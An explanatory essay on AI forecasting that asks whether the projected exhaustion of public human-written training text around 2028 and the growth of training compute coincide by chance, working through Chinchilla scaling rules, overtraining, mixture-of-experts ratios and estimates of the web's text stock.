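# Do the stock of training text and the compute to train on it grow together? Causal link, coincidence and what follows for AI forecasts

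## The observation, and the quantities it compares

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by reading text and predicting how it continues. Training them takes a lot of text, most of it from the public web, and a lot of computing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips called GPUs. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the inputs to AI and forecasts their growth, projected that around 2028 developers would be training on all the public human-written text worth using. If the trend at the time continued, the largest training runs would also have enough computing power to learn from all of that text at about the same date. The two supplies have different origins, since people wrote the web mostly for each other and chipmakers did not plan their factories around how much text it held.

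In an October 2024 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, host Daniel Filan described taking the largest training run then known and extending it at the historical growth rate of four to five times a year. He found that training runs would reach the computing power needed to train on the stock of text somewhere between 2028 and 2030. He asked Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, whether the agreement with Epoch's 2028 projection was a coincidence, or whether it had to happen if developers train their best models in a roughly optimal way.

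Sevilla thought it was a coincidence. He said the amount of text online had grown because internet access spread, which had nothing to do with AI or GPUs. Filan objected that the year 2028 came from extrapolating how much text developers feed to their models, which does have to do with AI. Sevilla agreed that AI affects when computing power reaches a given amount, but said the coincidence was that the training run the web's text could support is close in size to the run the world's GPUs could support. Filan had asked about two dates, so this comparison of two amounts left his question open, but he moved on to his next topic.

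### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

Before a language model reads text, software splits it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) takes one token as about 0.8 of an English word, so a trillion tokens is about 800 billion words. The 2024 update of this Epoch paper contains the 2028 projection.

A model is a collection of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts gradually to improve the model's predictions. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Well-known models have had tens or hundreds of billions.

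A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer spends on training one model. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Researchers write these large totals in powers of ten, so 5e28 means 5 × 10^28, or 5 followed by 28 zeros.

The text stock is all the public human-written text that developers could use for training. Much of it is poor, and training a model on the good part more than once can help. Villalobos and colleagues therefore estimate an effective stock, which excludes the poor text and gives credit for useful repetition. Dataset size is the number of distinct tokens in a single model's training data. When Villalobos and colleagues made their projection, the largest datasets that developers had disclosed held 10 to 15 trillion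 tokens, compared with an effective stock in the hundreds of trillions.

The exhaustion date is the year in which one training run uses the whole effective stock of text. After that, developers can no longer enlarge their datasets from that source at the previous rate. They can still train new models on the same text, so the phrase "running out" can be misleading.

### From an amount of text to an amount of computing

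To compare text with chips one has to express both in the same unit, and that takes two rules. The first gives the cost of training a model of a given size on a given amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Researchers usually approximate training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the 6 by counting operations in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training also requires a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many operations, or 4 FLOP. The count leaves out some work that grows with the length of the passage the model considers at once, which Kaplan and colleagues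 judged to be a small share of the total for the models they studied. They also left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, whereas later work counts all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference in detail, though it hardly matters for a model with trillions of parameters.

This first rule is close to an accounting identity. It holds for good and bad training plans alike, and it doesn't determine how much text a model should be trained on. A developer with a fixed budget could train a huge model on little text or a small one on a great deal.

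The second rule gives the split between parameters and tokens that predicts text best for a given amount of compute. To find it, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that a developer with more compute should increase parameters and tokens in about equal proportion. They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, an existing DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on a broad test of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

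Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens for every parameter, and "20 to 1" has since been shorthand for compute-optimal training, the split between model size and training data that gives the best model for a given amount of compute. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), treats the ratio as an empirical calibration against real training runs, not as a result derived from the fitted equations. The ratio held up when Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) checked it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They noticed that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, refitted the results under three interpretations of those counts, and got a ratio near 20 each time.

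With both rules in hand, the conversion takes three steps. Sevilla did it aloud on the podcast, with Filan correcting a slipped zero.

1. Start from an effective stock of 400 trillion tokens.
2. Divide by 20 tokens per parameter. The compute-optimal model for that much text has 20 trillion parameters.
3. Multiply 6 × 20 trillion × 400 trillion. The answer is 4.8e28, or about 5e28 FLOP.

That last figure is the text-implied compute, the training compute at which a compute-optimal model would need the whole effective stock. The table compares a training run of that size with four real models. Hoffmann and colleagues give the sizes of the first three, and Epoch AI lists the fourth, which Meta released in 2024. The final column uses the 6ND rule.

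| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2e23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0e23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9e23 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 38.5 | 3.8e25 |
| Run using the whole effective stock | 20 trillion | 400 trillion | 20 | 4.8e28 |

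Because a larger dataset calls for a proportionately larger model, the two rules together make compute grow with the square of the text:

training compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

Twice the text therefore means four times the compute, so converting an estimate of the stock into compute magnifies any error in it. A small example comes from the podcast, where Filan, just before the calculation, quoted a stock of 300 trillion tokens together with the figure of 5e28 FLOP. Both numbers appear in the June 2024 summary by Villalobos and colleagues, where 300 trillion is the rounded headline estimate. But 300 trillion tokens convert to only 2.7e28 FLOP. The 5e28 figure corresponds to 400 trillion tokens, where the projected curves cross according to the full paper.

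The arithmetic of the conversion is sound, but the 2022 rule it uses may not hold at this scale. Hoffmann and colleagues extended their results as far as a model of 10 trillion parameters, for which they projected 216 trillion tokens and 1.3e28 FLOP. Scaling that projection up to 400 trillion tokens gives about 4.4e28 FLOP. Both figures are extrapolations. The run in the last row of the table would use some 80,000 times the compute of Chinchilla, and Hoffmann and colleagues warned of significant uncertainty when extrapolating that far.

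Developers also exceed the 20 to 1 ratio on purpose, a practice called overtraining, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run once customers start using it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by August 2025 recent models with downloadable parameters were trained on about 20 times more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. The 5e28 figure is for a run that follows the ratio, so a developer who overtrains would need the whole stock of text at a lower level of compute.

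### Three different matches

Filan and Sevilla were each describing a real agreement between numbers, but not the same one. A third, looser claim often travels with theirs.

Filan observed that dataset size reaches the effective stock in about 2028, and that the compute of the largest training run reaches the text-implied level in about the same year. The compute date can be checked using Sevilla's estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra, one of the largest models of the time, took around 5e25 FLOP to train, with a possible error of a factor of five. Going from there to 5e28 FLOP is a thousandfold increase, which takes 4.3 years if compute grows fivefold a year and 5.0 years if it grows fourfold.

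Part of this match follows from the forecasting method. Villalobos and colleagues gave equal weight to two projections of dataset size. One extended the past growth of datasets, about 2.4 times a year. The other projected training compute and converted it to tokens with the 20-to-1 rule. The compute-based projection will reach the stock exactly when compute reaches the text-implied level, whatever the size of the stock. The projection from past dataset growth need not do so, and whether it agrees for a related reason depends on how closely developers have followed the rule.

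Sevilla had in mind a match of levels, between the text-implied compute of 5e28 FLOP and the compute the chip industry could supply. This comparison doesn't use growth rates for AI models. Earlier in the conversation, he had estimated that one year's output of H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, could deliver about 1e28 FLOP in a 100-day training run. He spoke loosely of "all the GPUs in the world", but Filan restated this more exactly as five years of production at that rate being enough to train on everything.

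No developer was near using that much. A run of 5e25 FLOP is a two-hundredth of what those H100s could have supplied in principle, which is why the levels could already look close in 2024 while the dates lay four years off. The Chinchilla rule is needed to convert tokens into FLOP, but it does not explain why the converted figure is close to the output of a chip factory. This leaves two questions, whether anything ties the amount that people have written to the number of GPUs that manufacturers can make, and whether a factor of five is close enough to need a cause. The answer to the second may depend on the year, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to the October 2026 count in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

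The third claim is that abundant digital text and fast GPUs arrived in the same era, a few decades into the history of computing, although either might have come long before the other. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview that these advances are intertwined and that it is no coincidence they arrived together. He was explaining something different from what Sevilla called a "happy coincidence", so the two remarks do not directly conflict. A shared history might explain why text and GPUs arrived within the same decades without explaining why the amounts are within a factor of five of each other. How tightly such a history could link the two is a separate question from either of the other matches.

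## How a model's training compute sets the amount of text it needs

Filan asked whether the two dates must agree if developers train their models roughly optimally. One can test this by running the 20-to-1 conversion backwards, from a compute budget to the amount of text a developer would want for it.

### The square-root relation

Solving compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens² for the text gives:

tokens ≈ √(training compute ÷ 0.3)

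A training run of 5e25 FLOP, the estimated compute used for Gemini Ultra, would need 13 trillion tokens of text. With a hundred times that compute, a developer would need only ten times the text, because the other factor of ten goes into a larger model. So if compute grows fourfold a year, the text needed doubles each year, and if compute grows fivefold, the text needed grows by a factor of 2.2.

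Villalobos and colleagues estimated the growth of dataset size from about 80 large language models in Epoch's database, all from papers published between 2010 and 2024. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size over time and found that datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. Compute growth implies a factor of 2.0 to 2.2, which falls inside that interval, so the two rates are compatible.

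For datasets to grow 2.4-fold a year at a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, compute would have to grow 5.8-fold a year. If compute grows more slowly than that, the number of tokens per parameter has to rise, as it did between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1-405B, from 1.7 to 38.5. Between those two models, datasets grew 52-fold and compute about 120-fold. At a constant ratio, that much compute would account for an 11-fold increase in text. The rise in tokens per parameter accounts for the remaining factor of almost five. Part of that rise was a one-time correction by developers after a 2022 finding that models of GPT-3's generation were too large for their data.

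### Two projections and their mixture

Villalobos and colleagues based their historical projection on the largest datasets of early 2024, which they estimated at around 10 trillion tokens, and assumed that dataset size would grow 2.4 times every year. At that rate, the largest datasets would pass a quadrillion tokens by the end of the decade. The researchers doubted that the trend could last that long, because growing compute had driven the demand for text, and electricity, chip production and money all limit how far compute can grow.

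Their compute-based projection accounts for those limits. It applies the square-root relation to a forecast by Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) of the compute used in each year's largest training run. The forecast is a wide probability distribution, and its upper end includes spending on compute that reaches 1% of world output. The resulting projection follows the historical one closely until about 2030 and then falls below it.

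Villalobos and colleagues combined the two projections by averaging their probabilities. For example, the chance that the largest dataset of 2028 will be smaller than a given size is the average of the chances under each projection. This treats the projections as equally likely to be right and keeps their disagreement in the final forecast, whereas averaging the two curves would hide it. Comparing the combined forecast with the projected stock of text gives a median exhaustion date of 2028. Their summary gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

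### Which half of the match is an identity

The dates have to match in the compute-based projection, because the text a model needs, √(C/0.3) tokens, equals a stock of S tokens exactly when its training compute C equals 0.3 × S².

The agreement between the two dates depends little on how much text the web holds. Villalobos and colleagues give a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens for the effective stock. The text-implied compute is 3e27 FLOP at the low end and 3e29 FLOP at the high end, so both dates are earlier with the smaller stock and later with the larger one. In either case, a forecaster who noticed the match would learn only that the conversion between text and compute had been done consistently.

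The historical projection doesn't use compute, so it need not agree with the compute-based one. The dates match only if today's datasets are about as large as today's compute implies and their annual growth factor is about the square root of compute's. Both conditions roughly held in 2024. A dataset that starts at 13 trillion tokens and grows 2.4 times a year reaches 400 trillion in 3.9 years, while compute takes 4.3 to 5.0 years to reach 5e28 FLOP. The dates therefore differ by between five months and a little over a year. But the measured growth rate is so uncertain that the 3.9 years could be anywhere from 3.1 to 5.5, so the data can't show a match to the nearest year.

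Part of the evidence for the starting point is also circular. Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of the regression because OpenAI and Google did not disclose the models' datasets. They argued that both would have fitted in anyway, because 5e25 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter comes to about 13 trillion tokens. This calculation assumes that developers follow the 20-token rule, so it can't be evidence that they do. The independent evidence comes from models with reported dataset sizes, such as DBRX with 12 trillion tokens and Llama 3 with 15 trillion.

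So Filan was right that a roughly optimal developer produces the match of dates. How well real developers fit that description depends on the ratio they use, and in general:

training compute ≈ 6 × tokens² ÷ (tokens per parameter)

Quadrupling the ratio cuts the text-implied compute to a quarter. At a given budget, it doubles the text.

### Whether the best ratio stays at 20

The 20-to-1 ratio looks reliable at the scale of the original experiments. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 replication attempt, found a best ratio of 25.6 when it kept five outlying experiments in the data, which is still consistent with 20. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the ratio declines slightly with scale, by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute, although they cautioned that the uncertainty was large. At that rate, the ratio would fall by only three to six over the five orders of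 magnitude between Chinchilla and a training run on the whole stock of text.

Other datasets give less consistent answers. An online essay, *Musings on Text Data Wall* (2024), collects several estimates of the exponent b in tokens ∝ C^b, which relates the optimal amount of training text to compute. If b is exactly 0.5, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated b at 0.50 to 0.54, depending on the method. Meta measured 0.53 for Llama 3, which puts the best ratio at 41 for a run of 3.8e25 FLOP. The Chinese developer DeepSeek measured 0.47 on its own data, which would put the ratio at 12 at about that scale. A plot from the AI company Imbue suggests about 0.59, which would mean a ratio of 154. The essay concludes that the best ratio at high compute could be anywhere from 20 to 200.

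These differences barely affect yearly growth. With Meta's exponent, compute growth of four to five times a year means text growth of 2.1 to 2.3 times, a little closer to the measured 2.4. The differences have a much larger effect on how much text a given amount of compute requires, because the exponent applies over many orders of magnitude of compute. On Meta's trend, a developer would want the full 400 trillion tokens at about 1.6e28 FLOP, compared with about 1.3e29 on DeepSeek's.

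The choice of formula also adds uncertainty. *Skaling* (2026) compares ways of fitting a set of training runs known as the Farseer data. At 2e25 FLOP, one order of magnitude beyond the data, the formula used for Chinchilla gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the paper's alternative formula and two estimates that assume no formula give 20 to 40. Curves that agree where there are measurements can therefore differ tenfold one order of magnitude beyond them, and the text-implied compute is more than three orders of magnitude higher still.

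All this matters less for a developer than for a forecaster. *Musings on Text Data Wall* points out that the curves of model quality against model size seem to flatten near the optimum as compute grows. A developer who misses the best ratio then loses little quality, so "needs" is a strong word for the text a given compute budget calls for.

### Overtraining

Developers also deliberately use more text per parameter than the best ratio, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the most profitable ratio with an economic model in which a developer divides a fixed amount of compute between training and serving customers. Demand rises with the AI model's quality and falls with its price. If customers are not very sensitive to price, the most profitable ratio is close to 20 to 1. If they are more sensitive, it is about five times that. One set of assumptions,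 with strong responses to both price and quality, gave around a hundred times the 20-to-1 ratio at 5e25 FLOP.

Villalobos and colleagues treated fivefold overtraining, or 100 tokens per parameter, as a reasonable choice for leading models. At a given compute budget, it takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text as compute-optimal training. Datasets grow by about that much in a year, so the stock would last about a year less. Hundredfold overtraining takes ten times as much text, and they projected that the stock would run out in 2025 with that much overtraining.

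They estimate that a model overtrained fivefold would exhaust the stock of text at about 6e27 FLOP of training compute. This figure corresponds to a stock of about 320 trillion tokens, close to their rounded estimate of 300 trillion. With the 400 trillion tokens used to get 5e28 FLOP, the same formula gives 9.6e27 FLOP. Most of the drop from 5e28 to 6e27 therefore comes from the higher ratio of tokens to parameters, and the rest from the smaller stock.

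Dataset size sometimes follows training compute only loosely. Meta trained its Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens each, while their training compute ranged from about 7e23 to 3.8e25 FLOP. A developer that has assembled a large dataset can use it for a family of models.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 400 trillion tokens would take only 1.9e25 FLOP, less than the estimate for Gemini Ultra. The leading developers therefore had enough compute to train a small model on the whole stock of text in 2024, but they had no good reason to use that much compute on one. *Musings on Text Data Wall* notes that publicly reported small models aren't trained on much more text than large ones, but has no explanation for this.

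### Mixture-of-experts models

The models behind the 20-to-1 rule are dense: every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. Such a model therefore has both a total parameter count and a smaller count of active parameters, those used for any one token. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, give the example of DeepSeekMoE, which has 16 billion parameters in total but only 2.8 billion active, and performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion.

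Idle parameters require no arithmetic, so training compute becomes 6 × active parameters × tokens. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared this formula with a fuller count of compute and found the two close at every level of sparsity (the share of experts left idle). They then trained models of varying sparsity on budgets from 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP. As sparsity rose, the best model for a given budget had more total parameters and fewer active ones. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute, so the same budget covers more text, and the larger total gives the model more capacity to learn from it.

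In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, used a plot by Abnar and colleagues to estimate how many training tokens a model needs per active parameter. He read from it that a model using one expert in eight needs about three times as many as a dense model, and one using one in 32 about six times as many. He multiplied six by the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta had found best for Llama 3, and said the result for the sparser model, 240, might well turn out to be optimal.

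Nesov estimates that the chips planned for OpenAI's Abilene site could support a training run of 4e27 FLOP in 2026. At 240 tokens per active parameter, that run would use 400 trillion tokens. At 120, the ratio he used for his less sparse case, it would use 280 trillion. The 20-to-1 rule gives 115 trillion.

Two other groups have published fits from which one can calculate the same multiplier. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues fitted a formula to over 280 training runs that used one expert per token. Tian and colleagues studied models that use four of 64 experts, plus one that is always active. The table shows how many times more tokens per active parameter a sparse model needs than a dense one with the same compute budget.

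| Training compute (FLOP) | Ludziejewski and colleagues, 8 experts | Ludziejewski and colleagues, 32 experts | Tian and colleagues, 64 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e20 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| 1e21 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 1e22 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

At 1e20 FLOP, the results of Ludziejewski and colleagues almost exactly match Nesov's multipliers of three and six. But their multiplier shrinks as compute grows, and if it kept shrinking at that rate, it would fall below one before 1e24 FLOP. The multiplier from Tian and colleagues grows instead, and would reach about 7.5 at 4e27 FLOP. Results from Abnar and colleagues also support growth, since they found that the best number of active parameters falls faster with sparsity on larger budgets. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026), a theoretical analysis, suggests something in between, because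 it derives the same exponents as for dense models when only active parameters are counted. However, its bounds describe the worst case and are not meant as tight predictions.

Another weakness of Nesov's 240 tokens per active parameter is that its two factors come from different companies' data. Tian and colleagues fitted dense and sparse models on the same data. If their formulas held at 4e27 FLOP, the sparse model would need 7.5 times the dense model's ratio of tokens to active parameters, but the dense ratio would have dropped to between six and seven. The product is about 49 tokens per active parameter, or some 180 trillion tokens for the run. That is less than half of Nesov's 400 trillion, though still well above 115 trillion. Because this result is extrapolated by a factor of ten million from runs of at most 3e20 FLOP, it gives more reason to doubt 240 than to trust 49.

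Newer work supports the direction of the effect. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), Sarkar, Tang and Zha of Amazon again found that sparser models do best with fewer active parameters. When they counted only FLOP, the best model was always the sparsest they considered. But very sparse models use real hardware less efficiently, partly because the chips spend time passing tokens between experts, so a less sparse model was best on a small cluster with a five-day limit. If that carries over to large clusters, developers will choose less sparse models, and need less text, than they would if they counted only FLOP.

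The next table shows the text-implied compute for a stock of 400 trillion tokens at several ratios, and how long training compute would take to reach each level from 5e25 FLOP if it grew four- to fivefold a year.

| Training practice | Tokens per (active) parameter | Text-implied compute (FLOP) | Years from 5e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | 20 | 4.8e28 | 4.3–5.0 |
| Llama 3 trend, extended | 59 | 1.6e28 | 3.6–4.2 |
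| Fivefold overtraining | 100 | 9.6e27 | 3.3–3.8 |
| Nesov's sparse model | 240 | 4.0e27 | 2.7–3.2 |

Filan's comparison used 5e28 FLOP, the figure for the Chinchilla rule. Developers who train at 100 or 240 tokens per parameter would use up the text one to two years before their compute reached that level. The dates agree again only if one recalculates the text-implied compute with the ratio developers actually use.

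### The sizes that developers have disclosed

The projection dates from 2024, so later datasets can test it. Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A year later, Alibaba's Qwen 3 used 36 trillion and Meta's Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion, according to Nesov. Those are 2.4 and 2.7 times Llama 3's total.

So growth kept to the projected rate over that year, or slightly exceeded it. This is a weak test, because a different starting point changes the answer. Villalobos and colleagues put the largest datasets of 2023 in their sample at roughly 4 trillion tokens, and growing from there to Scout's 40 trillion takes a rate of about 3.2 times a year. The comparison also uses record dataset sizes, whereas the 2.4 figure describes notable language models in general. And a token count alone doesn't show how much of a dataset is distinct, public and written by people,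 and only such text counts towards exhausting the stock.

If the largest dataset kept growing from Llama 3's size by a factor of 2.4 a year, it would hold about 86 trillion tokens in April 2026 and about 130 trillion in October. Given the confidence interval on the growth rate, the October figure could be anywhere from 70 to 240 trillion. If the largest dataset in October held only 40 trillion tokens, growth would be clearly below the trend.

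Developers who keep their datasets secret could be training on much more text than others have disclosed. Nesov estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both pretrained in 2024, may have taken about 3e26 FLOP each. That compute would correspond to 32 trillion tokens at a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, close to what Alibaba and Meta disclosed the next spring. With 240 tokens per parameter, it would be 110 trillion, more than a year ahead of the trend. Outsiders can estimate the compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, but they can't tell which token count is closer without knowing the number of active parameters.

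## How much public text exists and what makes it grow

The stock of text worth training on is estimated at 300 trillion tokens, with an interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the number of web pages. A training run on 110 trillion tokens, the upper figure for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, could have used about a third of the stock at the central estimate, or all of it at the low end.

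### Counting pages

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues began with the indexed web, the part that search engines cover. They used Google's index as a proxy for it and expected their sizes to be within a factor of two to five of each other. To estimate the index's size, they used a method from van den Bosch and colleagues, who had tracked the size of search engine indexes from 2006 to 2015.

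The method estimates the size of Google's index from the number of results Google reports for a word. If a word appears on 1% of the pages in a large sample of the web and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Villalobos and colleagues repeated this with 100 words, from common to rare, using word frequencies from RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of web text. Their estimates had a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

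To get from pages to tokens, they used data from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a sample of the web and publishes the copies. The average page in its archive held about 7,000 bytes of plain text (6,100 to 8,200), where a byte is roughly one English letter. The page's full size is 10 to 20 times larger, mostly because of layout code and scripts. One token takes up about 4 bytes of text (2 to 5). Multiplying the central values gives:

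250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is higher, at 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range many times and took the median of the results. It is probably higher because the ranges are lopsided. The index could be almost five times larger than its central value but only two and a half times smaller, and a token could take up half as many bytes as its central value but not many more.

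Text per page is the easiest factor to check. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages and 5.84 tebibytes of compressed plain text, or about 3,000 compressed bytes a page. If compression shrinks text to a third to a half of its original size, the average page holds 6,000 to 9,000 bytes of text, in line with the 2024 figure.

The page count is much less certain. Google's search tool for software developers reports about twice as many results as its ordinary website for the same word. Villalobos and colleagues used the developer tool, and using the website's numbers instead would lower their estimate of the indexed web to about 255 trillion tokens. But a 2024 article in their references puts Google's index at 400 billion documents, which would raise the estimate.

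Common Crawl's archive gives a firmer, lower figure. By 2024 it held over 250 billion page copies from only 75 billion distinct addresses, because many pages had been visited more than once. At 7,000 bytes per page, one copy from each address comes to about 130 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 100 to 260 trillion. Any developer can download this text. It leaves out pages that require a login, including a lot of social media, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out.

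### Counting writers

Villalobos and colleagues checked their page count against an estimate based on the number of internet users. They estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Assuming that each user writes the same amount every year, they scaled this figure by the number of users in each other year and added up all the years since 1950. The total is 3,100 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion.

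The number of users is the world's population multiplied by the share of people online. That share follows an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, climbs fastest when half the population is online, and then flattens as fewer people remain to join. The formula that Villalobos and colleagues fitted is:

share online = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.15 × (year − 2016)))

The curve rises from almost zero in 1950 to 50% in 2016 and 77% in 2024. The model calculates a total from only the curve's shape and the 2024 upload figure. Under its assumptions, people wrote about two thirds of the text in the decade to 2024.

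The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, publishes figures that can be used to check the curve. According to ITU statistics reported in ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo supera por* (2026), 15% of the world's population was online in 2005, and the share passed 25% in 2009 and 50% in 2019. The curve gives 16%, 26% and 61% for those years. For 2026 it gives 82%, while ITU (2026) estimates 76%, or 6.3 billion people. Adoption has therefore followed an S-curve, but since the 2010s it has run two to three years behind the fitted one. This lag makes little difference to the total, which depends mainly on how much people uploaded in 2024.

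That upload figure is rough. Villalobos and colleagues derived it from user statistics for the big platforms. Facebook, for example, has about 3 billion users, who on average make one post and five comments a month. They estimated that Facebook produces 10 trillion tokens a year, Twitter 1.5 trillion and Instagram 0.8 trillion. Meta's messaging apps carry far more text. They handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which Villalobos and colleagues converted to 165 trillion tokens a year.

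These four sources add up to about 177 trillion tokens, almost exactly the lower end of the 2024 upload estimate, so most of what the method counts at that end appears to be private conversation. The paper also converts messages to tokens incorrectly. The average message in the sample had 5.66 words, which is 7.1 tokens at 0.8 words per token, but the paper gives 4.5, apparently because someone multiplied by 0.8 instead of dividing. Correcting this would raise the messaging figure to about 260 trillion tokens a year but add nothing to the public stock.

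Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on closed platforms separately, by dividing each platform's accumulated text by its share of web traffic. If all platforms held as much text per visit as Facebook, their total would be 3,000 trillion tokens; if they held as much as Reddit, it would be 140 trillion. The geometric mean across four platforms is 760 trillion, which they expected to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

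| Collection | Central estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms and private messages | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

The whole-web figure is a loose upper bound on the indexed web. It doesn't confirm the 510 trillion estimate, because the method counts mostly private text and would give much the same answer if the indexed web were half or twice that size. It does rule out a vast reserve of human writing elsewhere. In a December 2024 feature in Nature, Villalobos estimated that proprietary content holds about another quadrillion tokens. Much of it is duplicated or low quality, and he thought that access to all of it would delay a developer's shortage by only a year and a half.

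### From raw text to effective stock

Much of the indexed web is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another of similar size if training on it produces a better model, a definition they admit is vague. They relied on two experiments to decide how much of the web to keep. Penedo and colleagues (2023) built RefinedWeb by removing duplicates and poor pages from Common Crawl, and models trained on it outperformed models trained on hand-selected collections. The filtering step removed around 30% of the text. Marion and colleagues (2023) cut a crawl to 20% of its size with standard filters, then removed the text that scored worst on several measures of quality. Their best model used half of what remained, or 10% of the original crawl. Adding the rest gave no benefit over repeating that 10%.

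From these results, Villalobos and colleagues judged with 95% confidence that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. The lower bound fits Marion and colleagues' experiment only as a share of the raw crawl, since they kept half of the deduplicated text. The difference between raw and deduplicated text matters because the 510 trillion tokens include duplicates. That number is the count of pages multiplied by their length, and many pages repeat the text of others.

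Existing collections offer a rough check. RedPajama-v2, an open dataset made from Common Crawl, has 30 trillion tokens, or 23% of the estimated 130 trillion in Common Crawl. RefinedWeb, which keeps only English text, has 5 trillion, or 4%. Developers who want text without copyright problems have far less to choose from. The Common Pile contains only public-domain and openly licensed text, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. It is 8 terabytes, or about 2 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each.

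The other adjustment, for repeated training on the same data, raises the figure. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) measured how much extra passes through a dataset help compared with new text. Nature reported that a model trained on a dataset four times learned about as much as one trained on an equal total amount of fresh text, but the benefit fell off quickly after that. Their fitted formula implies that repetition can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues capped this multiplier at five because getting near 15 would take a very wasteful number of passes, and developers typically make between one and four. Their summary puts the gain from repetition at two- to fivefold.

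The middle of each range, in proportional terms, is 20% for quality and about 3.2 for repetition. That gives:

510 trillion × 0.20 × 3.2 ≈ 320 trillion tokens

This agrees with the rounded estimate of 300 trillion. But only about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct text, and the rest come from counting repeated training on it. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, they will contain all the distinct good text about 1.3 years before training runs use the whole effective stock. Between those two points, developers can add tokens only by repeating text. If Grok 3 or GPT-4.5 did train on 110 trillion tokens of public text, the run was equivalent to about one pass through all the distinct good text.

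Combining the ranges for all the factors, treated as independent, gives a 90% interval of roughly 80 to 1,300 trillion tokens, close to the published 100 to 1,000 trillion. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of the variance comes from the number of pages in Google's index, and less than a third comes from the quality and repetition adjustments together. A better count of web pages would therefore narrow the estimate more than further experiments on filtering would.

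### More people, longer pages

Text accumulates faster when more people write or each person writes more, and it disappears when websites close. The table lists measured rates for these changes. The user figures come from ITU, and Villalobos and colleagues collected most of the others.

| Quantity | Change per year |
|---|---|
| World population | just under 1% |
| Internet users | 2.9% in 2024, 3.3% in 2025, about 3% in 2026 |
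| Tweets per Twitter user | roughly constant |
| Wikipedia pages | 2.6% |
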